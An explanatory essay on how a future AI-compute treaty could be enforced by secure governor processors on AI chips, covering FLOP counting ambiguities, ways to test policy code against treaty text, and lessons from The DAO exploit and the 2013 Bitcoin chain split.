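# When a treaty's wording and the code on AI chips disagree: which one governs

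## How a treaty limit becomes a rule that a chip enforces

A future treaty could limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, running for months, so the chips are a natural place to check such a limit. Some researchers have therefore proposed putting a small secure processor, called the governor, beside or inside every AI chip. The governor would run a program, called the policy code, that measures the chip's work and either reports it to other states or stops it at the agreed limit.

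States negotiate and accept the treaty text (the binding wording and its annexes), and engineers then write separate policy code to carry it out. A divergence occurs when the code gives a different result from the text, correctly interpreted. A chip might block a training run that the treaty permits (over-enforcement) or allow one that it forbids (under-enforcement). Someone then has to know which version governs, who may settle what the text means, and what the chips do in the meantime.

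No treaty now in force relies on AI chips to enforce its limits. The best descriptions of how such chips would work are in design papers, chiefly three reports from April 2025 that the British research agency ARIA commissioned on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG).

### One limit in four stages

Suppose the treaty text reads, "No training run above 10^24 FLOP without approval." A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one elementary step of arithmetic. Regulators already measure training in this unit. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), which is ten times the limit in this example.

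Governments can use the sentence as it stands, but it leaves open questions such as whose approval is needed and when a run begins and ends. If a company trains a model, stops, and trains it further a month later, it is also unclear whether that is one run or two. States can argue such points as cases come up, but nobody can write the program without an answer to each of them.

The answers go into a technical specification. The most important is the counting rule, the agreed method for converting physical activity on the chips into a number that can be compared with the limit. "Approval" also has to become something a machine can test, such as a message that identifies the run and carries the digital signature of a named authority. Each of these choices is an interpretation of the treaty, even if it was made by an engineer with no authority to interpret it.

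The next step is the policy code, which keeps a running total of operations for each training run, checks for a valid approval before the total passes 10^24, and takes whatever step the agreement prescribes if there is none. Keeping the total is difficult because a run is spread across many chips. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would together reach 10^24 in 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days, but each chip would have performed only a thousandth of the work. A governor with access only to its own chip's count would never detect a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of the flexHEG reports, therefore proposes that the governors exchange authenticated messages. The system combines these into a single claim, for instance that a model took less than X FLOP in total, without revealing the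 exact figure.

None of the treaty's wording remains on the chip. A computation continues or halts, and a signed record of it exists or does not. A mistake can enter at any handover between the treaty and the chip, and an outside observer may be unable to tell a misreading of the treaty from a programming bug.

Even a perfect translation of a treaty limit into code cannot fix a badly chosen limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving a model took fewer than X operations does not prove that a limit of X serves the purpose for which states agreed to it. A limit that failed to serve that purpose would be a defect in the treaty, not a disagreement between the treaty and the code, because the code would still do what the text requires.

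### The governor and its enclosure

In the flexHEG design, the governor is a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything else, with access to the data and instructions that pass in and out. Petrie and colleagues want the processor's design to be open source so that suspicious governments can inspect it. Ansari observes that concentrating the controls in one place makes them easier to protect physically but also creates a single point of failure.

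A secure enclosure surrounds the governor, the chip and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its claims. The mechanism can also be designed to blow microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip.

The code has to change over time, so the governor accepts updates, but only if parties designated in advance have digitally signed them. These parties could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. An approver is a state or bloc whose signature is required. To keep old code from staying in use, the governor could also block any chip that has not installed an update within a set period; Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example.

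Attestation lets a distant government learn what software a device is running. The hardware uses a protected key to sign a statement about the software loaded on it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that statement. This check exposes a substituted program, but a chip running exactly the code that every approver signed can pass it even if that code misapplies the treaty.

### Chips that report and chips that block

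*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two main kinds of agreement that could use this hardware. In a verification-based agreement, the chips produce evidence and the states act on it, but nothing on the chip prevents a violation. A state that breaks the rules or withholds evidence can expect the others to retaliate by other means, probably including ending their own compliance. In a ruleset-based agreement, the governors themselves block forbidden computations. No state can lift the block alone, because new rules need signatures from all or most participants.

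For reporting, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). A guarantee about future use also needs a tamper response that disables the chip. Otherwise, a government could make the promise now and physically remove the governor later.

It also changes the consequences of a divergence. Suppose a bug makes the governors count every operation twice, and a company plans a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is comfortably legal under the example treaty. If the chips only report, other states receive a figure of 1.2 × 10^24 and suspect a breach, but the run continues. The accused government can explain, open its records and ask for a recount. The agreement may still unravel if the other states disbelieve the explanation, but people would have to make that decision, and they can look at the code first.

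If the chips block the run, it stops at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the legal limit, even though no official decided that it should. The government of the country where the data centre stands cannot fix the error alone, because its chips accept only corrections that the other approvers have signed. This requirement makes a ruleset attractive because it keeps a state from leaving the agreement by rewriting its own chips, but it applies equally to bug fixes.

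Under-enforcement is less visible and may be worse. If the bug halves the count, a run of 1.8 × 10^24 registers as 9 × 10^23. Reporting chips then issue a false certificate, and rivals rely on it unless their intelligence services know better. Blocking chips let the run proceed, and the developer will very likely argue that whatever the chips allow must be lawful. Aarne and Petrie worry about a related case, in which one state secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the controls and then refuses to sign any change that would close the gap. They have a security vulnerability in mind, but a loophole in the policy code that only one state has noticed could work in much the same way.

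Partly for this reason, they think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, because the other side can respond as soon as it detects a defection. They argue that rulesets guard against a sudden collapse into an unrestricted race. They would also prefer a ruleset if a few hours of violation could bring a decisive advantage, but they do not currently find this very plausible. The stability argument rests on a simple model of two blocs with assumed payoffs, so it deserves some weight, but not much.

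Real agreements would probably use code both to block some computations and to report on others. A FLOP limit is among the easier rules to automate because it is a number. Whether a computation is malicious often depends on what someone later does with the result, which no program on the chip can establish. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise: the code would prohibit certain dangerous training outright, and states would share verifiable test results for other powerful models. Under such a treaty, one bug might produce a false report and another might shut down a cluster, so drafters would need provisions for both.

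### Two senses of "governs"

The text or the code can govern legally, by setting what the states owe each other and so who has broken the agreement, or physically, by determining whether the computation runs. On the chip, the installed code always determines what runs.

A precedence clause, the provision that decides which version prevails when the two disagree, directly settles only the legal question. If the treaty gives precedence to its text, the government of the company whose run stopped at half the limit is legally right from the first day. But the chips stay blocked, because the governor checks for signatures and a legal ruling doesn't provide one. They restart only after the approvers sign corrected code and the chips install it. Also, if the approvers sign code with a limit of 5 × 10^23, the chips will apply that lower limit even though nobody has amended the treaty.

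Some features described in the flexHEG papers would have physical effects that no later decision could reverse. One is the fuses, which could blow if the tamper sensors misfire. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could permanently allow any workload once certain authorities have approved it, as a protection against abuse of power. If an interpretation body (the court, council or commission with power to settle what a treaty term means) later found that approval mistaken, the chips would still allow the workload.

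Aarne and Petrie also sketch a design for blocs that do not trust each other. Each bloc supplies its own governor, built to a common specification, and the device locks down whenever the two governors' outputs differ. If two honest teams read an ambiguous term differently, the device would lock down. This is a defensible default, but it is also a rule about what happens during a dispute, and hardware engineers will have made that rule unless the treaty's drafters address it.

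When a treaty uses chips only to verify compliance, what governs legally and what governs in practice are closer together, because the chips block nothing and governments decide the consequences. The more a treaty relies on chips to block activity, the less a clause giving its wording precedence over the code achieves, unless the treaty also requires those who approve code changes to sign a correction.

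### How ready the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated both counting operations on the chip and producing flexHEG-style claims as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. A scheme in which several parties must sign before a training run can start was rated speculative. "Without approval" would require something close to this scheme if several governments had to give the approval. The deployable mechanisms are mostly familiar, such as physical inspection and cloud companies' billing records. Ansari worked from published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so a few of the grades may be harsh.

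Ansari would also accept tamper evidence, modeled on nuclear inspections, instead of a tamper-proof enclosure. If Petrie and Aarne are right about the hardware, tamper evidence would be enough for chips that report but not for chips that block.

Replacing the existing stock of chips also takes time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governors would displace the others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts serious work. For a manufacturer that started in December 2026, that would be between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted parts could arrive sooner but might be easier for an attacker to detach.

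Treaty proposals already include verification on the chip, although the hardware for it is not ready. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four include verification on the chip and four include approval by an authority before training, but only two include both, as in the 10^24 example. The paper covers only technical feasibility, not the institutions that would resolve disputes.

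Other assessments are more hopeful. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware, though others would need major investment. Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify compliance, but that cheaters could probably get around the chip-based methods until research has advanced substantially. These views are compatible. Existing tools may well suffice for an agreement that inspectors can check, but a drafter can infer little from that about a governor that applies a rule by itself.

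One recent approach would not need a jointly trusted governor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's data traffic when the two sides share no processor that both trust. The method produces raw evidence of what the chips did, and later analysis would determine whether that complied with a rule. Somebody's software would still have to implement the counting rule, but a bug in it could not halt a data centre.

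### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official accounts. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council described a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026". The differences in the subject's name and the date matter little, but they arose within only a few sentences.

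Ahead of the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On his return, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" with President Xi but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent also reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to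 keep humans in charge of military AI*. None of these reports mentions a limit on training computation.

The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes two rival wider groupings, and by its account neither checks anyone's training runs. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and it now has 37 members. The US-led Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration on supply chains with 26 signatories.

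*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how the two countries could turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, which is the step from treaty text to technical specification. It finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements both governments could accept will need further research and testing.

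## Finding where the wording and the code can disagree

Two engineers acting in good faith can measure the same training run, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether it exceeds a limit as specific as 10^24 FLOP. Other disagreements come from mistakes, and some come from governments that knowingly read the treaty differently. A software patch fixes only some of these disagreements, so a drafter has to be able to tell them apart.

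### One training run, several totals

Suppose a company trains a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 2.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). Engineers usually estimate the computation as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, running the model forwards to make a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula gives 9.24 × 10^23 FLOP for this model, about 8% below the limit.

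The backward step uses intermediate results from the forward step, and keeping all of them takes a lot of memory. Developers often discard some and compute them again later. If the chips repeat the whole forward step, the number of operations per parameter and token rises from six to about eight, and the total becomes 8ND, or 1.23 × 10^24. That is over the limit, even though the repetition adds nothing to the finished model.

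Suppose also that 600 billion of the training tokens are synthetic, written by another AI model that also has 70 billion parameters. Writing text takes only the forward step, about 2N operations per token, so producing the synthetic tokens took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding that to the original 9.24 × 10^23 gives 1.008 × 10^24, less than 1% over the limit.

Whether the company has complied therefore depends on what "training computation" means. It could mean the operations needed to train the model without repeated work, everything the chips do while training it, or all the work behind the model, including producing its data. The purpose of the limit helps a little. If states chose the 10^24 limit because computation is a rough proxy for how capable a model can become, repeated operations should probably not count, and the operations used to produce synthetic data probably should. If they chose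 it because outsiders can estimate computation from the number of chips and the hours they run, counting every operation is simpler.

### Telling the causes apart

A coding bug makes a program depart from its specification. Petrie and Aarne describe one that could arise when chips work together. One chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back with a stated total of 3,000. If the governor on the original chip keeps a single running total, it adds the 3,000 to its own 2,000 and records 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that each governor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed and send the whole list along with the data. They estimate that the list would take roughly 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with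 the gigabytes that chips in a training cluster already exchange.

Of all the causes, this one is most clearly an error in the code, because 5,000 is wrong under any reading of the treaty. Engineers from rival states can repeat the test, get the same wrong number and agree on the repair without legal advice.

When a term is ambiguous, the code may contain no error. Code that counts repeated operations can match its specification exactly, and so can code that leaves them out. The ambiguity shows up when two competent teams work from the same sentence and get different totals. Every run that repeats its whole forward step comes out a third higher if the repeated operations are counted. The treaty or the specification should say whether to count them.

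Sometimes the governments know about both readings and each insists on its own. Negotiators may have left the term vague because neither side would have signed the other's definition. Evidence of such a disagreement is mostly in the documents, such as rival proposals from the negotiations or one government's objection when the parties approved the specification. One government then considers the installed code correct and the other considers it wrong, and both can be sincere. Patching the code would settle the dispute in one government's favor.

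A case nobody foresaw can be harder to spot, because a program usually returns an answer even in situations its programmers didn't consider. Suppose a hardware failure destroys part of the company's work, and the company has to repeat a tenth of the run from an older saved copy. The chips will have performed 1.016 × 10^24 operations by the end, but the lost work contributed nothing to the model. If neither the treaty nor the specification covers lost work, a simple counter will include it and may stop the run, although nobody decided that it should. The negotiating record will contain nothing about lost work, and the result may surprise even the programmers.

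Technical change can also make the code diverge from the text after signature, even if nobody edits either. Suppose the policy code checks a company's declared total against 6ND. That works for a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token, but a sparse model uses only some of them. If a sparse model has 700 billion parameters but uses 70 billion for each token, putting all 700 billion into the formula gives a result ten times too high. The formula may have suited every model the drafters knew about. This kind of divergence doesn't appear in the early cases, but it becomes common as developers adopt the new technique.

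AI training changes quickly enough to make this a practical concern. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised on how to measure training computation under the EU AI Act. They wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, partly because "reasoning" models had since arrived. A treaty could take longer than a year to negotiate.

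When the wording and the code seem to disagree, engineers can first rerun the disputed computation, or a small copy of it, and compare the result with the specification. A mismatch points to a bug. If the code does what the specification requires, the next step is to compare the specification with the treaty, where engineers have no special authority. They may still find a plain error in the specification, such as 10^23 where the treaty has 10^24, which the code has correctly implemented. If there is no such error, someone has to ask what the parties meant and whether they had considered the matter at all.

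### Two published counting rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has already drafted a complete treaty with this limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10^23.

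Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about the meaning of qualitative language. "10^24" does leave less room for disagreement than "dangerously large", but much of the disagreement is then about how to count operations. Their draft defines FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done" and a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters through learning or search. The definitions mention neither repeated operations nor synthetic data.

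"Operations done" favours counting the repeated operations, because the chips performed them. On that reading, the 70-billion-parameter run reaches 1.23 × 10^24 operations and the treaty prohibits it. The synthetic tokens are harder to classify. Generating text does not by itself optimise any parameters, so the operations used to produce a dataset beforehand probably fall outside the definition. But the definition includes reinforcement learning, in which a language model typically generates text as part of its own training, so two teams could reasonably disagree about where the training process begins. Scher and colleagues present the treaty text as an illustration and leave much of the detail to later annexes. A technical body under the agreement could also propose changes to the definitions.

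The European Commission (2025) gave more detail in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, as BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) notes, but they describe how the Commission intends to supervise and enforce the Act. Their general rule is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Companies may leave out operations repeated to save memory. They must include the compute used to generate synthetic data, even data they later discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

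Under these rules, the example run comes to 1.008 × 10^24 if the synthetic tokens are private and 9.24 × 10^23 if they are public. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The exception is a sensible concession to companies, but it would be hard for a governor to apply because the chip's operations don't show whether a dataset is public. Another exclusion, for failed experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something, would be hard to apply for the same reason: the chip's operations don't show whether an experiment meets that description.

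A more complete definition can therefore be harder to automate. The governor would need outside information for each of these exceptions, and someone would have to vouch for it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a method that might help. An auditor inspects a dataset and attests to its hash, a short digital fingerprint, and the chips' record of incoming data can then be checked against that hash. The method is meant to confirm that people produced the data, but an auditor could presumably also use it to attest that a dataset is public.

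Their FLOP counter also shows that one program can count both too much and too little under the same rule. It tallies the operations on every chip that could have influenced the result, so it would normally include the repeated operations that the Commission leaves out. They acknowledge that it may miss work on data that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic examples of reasoning. The Commission would count those attempts if they were part of producing a private dataset. If a treaty adopted the Commission's rule and the chips used this counter unchanged, enforcement could be too strict on some runs and too lax on others, even if the programmers had made no mistakes.

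The two rules also treat number formats differently. Chips can store a number in 8, 16 or 32 bits, and arithmetic on longer numbers takes more work. The Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw total and its equivalent in 16-bit operations. They give no formula for converting operations, but they measure chip capacity in a unit proportional to the number of bits. If the same proportion applied to operations, a 32-bit operation would count as two. An 8-bit operation would still count as one, because the raw total would be the higher figure. Large training runs mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so the difference would seldom decide a case, but policy code written for one rule would still be wrong under the other.

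The Commission also accepts estimates with an overall error margin of 30%. A company that reports 9.24 × 10^23 is within the margin if the true figure is between about 6.5 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^24. A regulator can handle this range by asking for records when a company comes close to a threshold. But a governor that blocks computations needs an exact stopping point, so the drafters would have to decide whether it stops the run when its own count reaches the limit or allows for measurement error.

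Companies may also choose how to measure compute. They can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, or calculate the total from the model's design, as with 6ND. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but 40% would have given about 5.3 × 10^23. Measured utilisation can also include repeated operations, which 6ND leaves out. A governor on the chip is closer to the first method, while a company planning a run will probably start from 6ND. Their totals for the same run could differ even if both followed the guidelines.

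Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates by default and listing the exceptions. They also warn that science alone cannot answer several of the measurement questions, because the answers depend on what the regulation is for. That seems right for a treaty as well. Engineers can tell negotiators what each way of counting would take to implement, but the choice between them is political.

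### What happens when people turn law into code

The closest evidence on how writing policy code would go comes from domestic law. People who encoded legislation long assumed they could translate it literally into code, but researchers have come to doubt this, as Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) recount in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*.

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, asked several legally trained people to encode the same parts of Australia's copyright legislation over two weeks. Their versions diverged unless they had agreed on the key terms beforehand, according to the summary by Bae (2026) in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. Because the participants had legal training, they are unlikely to have diverged because they didn't know how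 to read a statute. The results were preliminary, however, and coders who agree may share a wrong reading.

Adding lawyers to a programming team may not be enough either. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher et al., 2024) studied fifteen teams that tried to turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Six teams combined computer scientists with legal experts, and the rest had only computer scientists. Most of the resulting tools gave incorrect legal advice, tending to apply harsher standards than the law did, and the participants did not notice the errors. Bankruptcy law involves more judgment than a FLOP limit, so the error rate may not carry over to a treaty. But the tendency towards harsher standards suggests that treaty code could over-enforce, and relying on a programming team to notice its own misreadings would be unwise.

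Korean law gives benefits to small and medium enterprises, and listed companies disclose every year whether they qualify. Bae wrote the legal test as a program and compared its results with 10,901 of these disclosures. The program's results matched 83–86% of them. The match rose to 89–90% when the program also modelled a transitional provision, which let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. That provision is in an addendum to an amendment, not in the main text of the statute.

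A programmer working only from a treaty's headline limit could easily make the same kind of omission. Under MIRI's draft, for example, any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as further training, which has a ceiling of 10^23. If the 70-billion-parameter model were an update of such a model, the run would be about nine times its limit instead of 8% under it. To apply the right limit, the governor would need the date the model was first created.

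The Korean addendum could also be read in two ways, which gave different answers for 189 of the disclosures. The companies' statements matched the author's reading in 130 of those and the rival reading in the other 59. Bae takes this as support for the author's reading but does not treat the question as settled. That caution is justified, because companies can share a mistaken view of the law. Records of practice under a treaty would be useful in the same limited way, but they would not exist until the treaty had been in operation for some time.

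Numerical rules can also be read in more than one way. Bae cites a study of Italy's electoral law in which competing readings, applied to the same 2022 voting data, produced different lists of elected deputies, and only one reading reproduced the official result. A FLOP limit is probably more like an electoral formula than like bankruptcy law, because the limit and the formula both turn counted quantities into an outcome.

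### Testing the code before it takes effect

Negotiators could agree on a list of test cases before they sign. Each case would describe a training run in enough detail for a program to process it, and the parties would record the correct result. Public administrations already use lists like this. Lawyers at the French tax administration wrote test cases for the income tax, and an independent system called Mlang passed all 476 usable cases for 2018, according to Bae.

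For the example treaty, the list could start with variants of the 70-billion-parameter run. For each variant on its own, the table gives the total under each possible answer.

| What happened in the run | Total if the extra work counts | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The chips repeated the whole forward step | 1.23 × 10^24 | 9.24 × 10^23 |
| A private model wrote 600 billion of the training tokens | 1.008 × 10^24 | 9.24 × 10^23 |
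| The private model wrote 6 trillion tokens, and the company kept one in ten | 1.764 × 10^24 | 1.008 × 10^24 |
| A failure forced the company to repeat a tenth of the run | 1.016 × 10^24 | 9.24 × 10^23 |
| The chips used 32-bit numbers, and each operation could count as two | 1.848 × 10^24 | 9.24 × 10^23 |

In every row except the one on discarded text, the answer decides whether the run is over the limit. If the negotiators cannot agree on a row, they have found an ambiguity or a real difference of view while they can still change the treaty's wording. They may decide to leave the question open, but they will know that the engineers must not settle it for them.

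The list also needs simple cases with one right answer, such as the exchange between two chips that should total 3,000. It should include a run of exactly 10^24 FLOP, which is not "above" the limit, and state how much measurement error is acceptable. The error margin matters because the counter that Petrie and Aarne sketch adds a small allowance for work a chip does while it is still sending data, so the count may be slightly too high even when the program works as intended.

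Someone who did not write the code should write at least some of the tests. Bae found that grading a legal program against the grader's own reading can make it look better than it is. If the same team writes the code and the expected answers, any misreading of the treaty will probably appear in both, and the code will pass.

Another way to find ambiguities is to have two teams write the policy code separately and compare the results. The Australian experiment suggests that coders should agree on key terms if the aim is consistent code. But to find ambiguous terms, the teams should each start from the treaty text and not confer until both have finished, because a shared specification would already contain somebody's choices. Aarne and Petrie's design with two governors in one device relies on a similar comparison, but a disagreement there locks the chip, while a disagreement before deployment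 takes up only the engineers' time.

Comparing separate encodings of the same law can reveal a rule that one of them leaves out. The French public finance administration has used Catala, a programming language designed for writing law as code, for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). When researchers encoded France's family benefits rules in Catala, their results matched the official simulator and exposed a rule that another program, OpenFisca, had omitted, as Bae recounts.

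Engineers can use software to find inputs that produce such a disagreement. Bae also describes work in which a solver, a program that searches for combinations meeting a set of logical conditions, found inputs on which AI-written versions of EU provisions gave different answers. For policy code, a similar search might turn up a case that a human tester might not think to try, such as a sparse model trained on partly public synthetic data.

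Agreement between two versions, however, is weaker evidence that they are correct than it looks. If each fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both should fail on only one in 100 million. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Programmers at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. Individually, the versions were very reliable, but they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

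The same thing could happen with FLOP counting. Engineers in rival states read many of the same technical papers, and both teams may use 6ND out of habit. Both programs would then give 9.24 × 10^23 for the example run, so comparing them would not reveal the question of repeated operations. Finding such questions also requires other methods, like those used in later work with Catala on French housing benefits. Researchers there found small interpretive choices through legal analysis and interviews, without relying on a comparison of outputs. Treaty lawyers could do similar work by going through the specification with the engineers and asking why they made each choice.

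Formal verification can give much stronger assurance against bugs than testing. Engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone ran. They could prove, for example, that the governors never count the same operation twice, whatever pattern of messages the chips exchange. The proof would still depend on assumptions about the hardware, including that the chip reports its operations correctly.

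But the proof only shows that the code matches the specification, and the specification is somebody's interpretation of the treaty. Engineers could prove one counter correct against a specification that includes repeated operations and another correct against a specification that excludes them. Both proofs would be valid, yet the counters would give different totals for the example run. If the parties adopted a formula as the legal rule itself, the formula could not differ from the treaty, though they would still have to agree on what to put into it. Otherwise, the specification needs its own legal review, with a note beside each counting choice citing the treaty provision behind it.

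No test suite or proof covers a situation that nobody has thought to describe. To find such situations, states could run the policy code for several months in a mode that only records which computations it would have blocked. Real training runs would bring up hardware failures, unfamiliar model designs and other cases missing from the list, and the code's mistakes would not stop anyone's work. The parties could then add those cases to the list and retest the code on the whole list whenever training methods change. The European Commission's guidelines similarly allow for changes to the list of excluded computation as the technology develops.

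## What happened when agreements were left to software

Some errors in policy code will appear only in use, however carefully states test it. For more than a decade, people have let programs that are similarly hard to stop once they start control large sums of money. Some of those programs did things that almost nobody involved had expected, and people then had to argue about whether the software or the expectation was right.

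Most of the programs were smart contracts, which hold or transfer assets according to rules written into their code. They usually run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. Each computer runs the same code on the same inputs, so the parties don't need to trust a bank to carry out the deal. They also have no clerk who might notice that something has gone badly wrong and refuse to process the transaction.

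### Two meanings of "code is law"

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law" in 1999 to describe the internet. He argued that four forces shape what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built or natural features of the world (De Filippi and Hassan, 2018, *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*). On the internet the architecture is software, so the people who write it regulate everyone who uses it. A website that rejects passwords of fewer than twelve characters regulates its users in this sense, but nobody thinks a court has to defer to its code.

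The phrase "code is law" later took on a stronger meaning among users of Ethereum, the blockchain that made smart contracts popular. Crafa (2022), in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi*, describes it as the principle that the code defines the deal and prevails in a dispute. She credits the principle to Lessig, but it doesn't follow from his description. Someone can accept that a faulty governor will stop a training run and still deny that the treaty forbids the run.

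Publishers of music, films and e-books use copy protection software to prevent illegal copying. Copyright law permits some copying, for instance for teaching or parody, but De Filippi and Hassan note that the software rarely distinguishes between uses and often blocks the lawful ones too. After a 1996 copyright treaty, many countries also made it illegal to bypass the protection without the right holder's permission. A user could therefore have a right to copy something and still break the law by bypassing the protection. A treaty that forbade all tampering with governors could put a government in the same position if its chips wrongly blocked a legal run.

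### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers, launched on Ethereum in the spring of 2016. Investors bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to finance. They put in about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, according to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The fund's website explained how the fund worked, but under the fund's terms these explanations were only educational. If they conflicted with the code, the code controlled.

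Investors could leave the fund and withdraw their share. The withdrawal function checked an investor's balance, paid out the ether and only then set the balance to zero. On Ethereum the recipient of a payment can itself be a program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. Suppose a program with a balance of 100 ether requests a withdrawal, receives 100 and immediately requests another. Its balance is still 100 because the function has not yet reached the step that sets it to zero, so the fund pays again. After twenty rounds the program has received 2,000 ether. Every instruction has run exactly as written, and setting the balance to zero before paying would have prevented the repeated payments.

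On 17 June 2016, somebody used this method to take about 3.6 million ether, roughly 30% of the fund. The next day, someone claiming to be the taker argued in an anonymous open letter that the terms made the code the whole agreement and the code allowed these withdrawals, so anyone who took the ether back would be seizing lawful property. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the letter, but the terms made its argument a serious one.

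The taker couldn't spend the ether immediately, because the fund's code held it for at least 27 days. Ethereum's developers and users spent that time arguing about whether to intervene. On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. This was a hard fork, meaning that computers running the old and new software no longer accept each other's ledgers. A minority refused the change because they thought a ledger was not worth much if people could rewrite it when they disliked a result. They kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the withdrawals still stand.

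Crafa concludes that when large sums are at stake, nobody is really willing to treat a security error as part of the contract they signed. That slightly overstates the case, since Ethereum Classic's users were willing to let the result stand. But most of the network was not, and many who adopted the new software had never invested in The DAO or agreed to its terms. The clause giving the code priority could bind only the investors, so it could not stop the wider group that controlled the ledger. No court ever ruled on the letter's argument.

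This is some evidence that a treaty clause giving the code precedence would not reliably settle disagreements. If the code produced a surprising and sufficiently harmful result, the governments that lost by it would probably look for a way around the clause in the middle of a dispute.

### A rule that nobody had written

Anyone who read The DAO's code carefully enough could have found its flaw. Three years earlier, Bitcoin users had run into a rule that was much harder to find.

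Bitcoin groups payments into blocks. Every computer on the network checks each new block against the rules and either adds it to the ledger or rejects it. Version 0.8 of the main software, released in February 2013, used a different database from earlier versions. The old database could lock only a limited number of entries at once while it processed a block. The developers had not thought of this limit as one of Bitcoin's rules.

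On 11 March 2013, the Bitcoin network received a block of transactions that drew on an unusually large number of earlier payments. Computers running version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software accepted the block, but many running older versions ran out of database locks and rejected it, although it broke no written rule. The network now had two growing ledgers, and a payment on one might not exist on the other. At least one person spent the same bitcoins twice, apparently as an experiment.

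The new version was correct under the published rules. It also had about 60% of the network's computing power behind it, according to BIP 50, the developers' own account of the split. The developers still chose to return to the old ledger, because many users had not upgraded and their software would never have accepted the new ledger. Two large groups of miners, the operators who assemble blocks, went back to version 0.7, and within hours the old ledger had overtaken the new one. The developers then released an update that kept the old limit for about two months to give everyone time to prepare for its removal.

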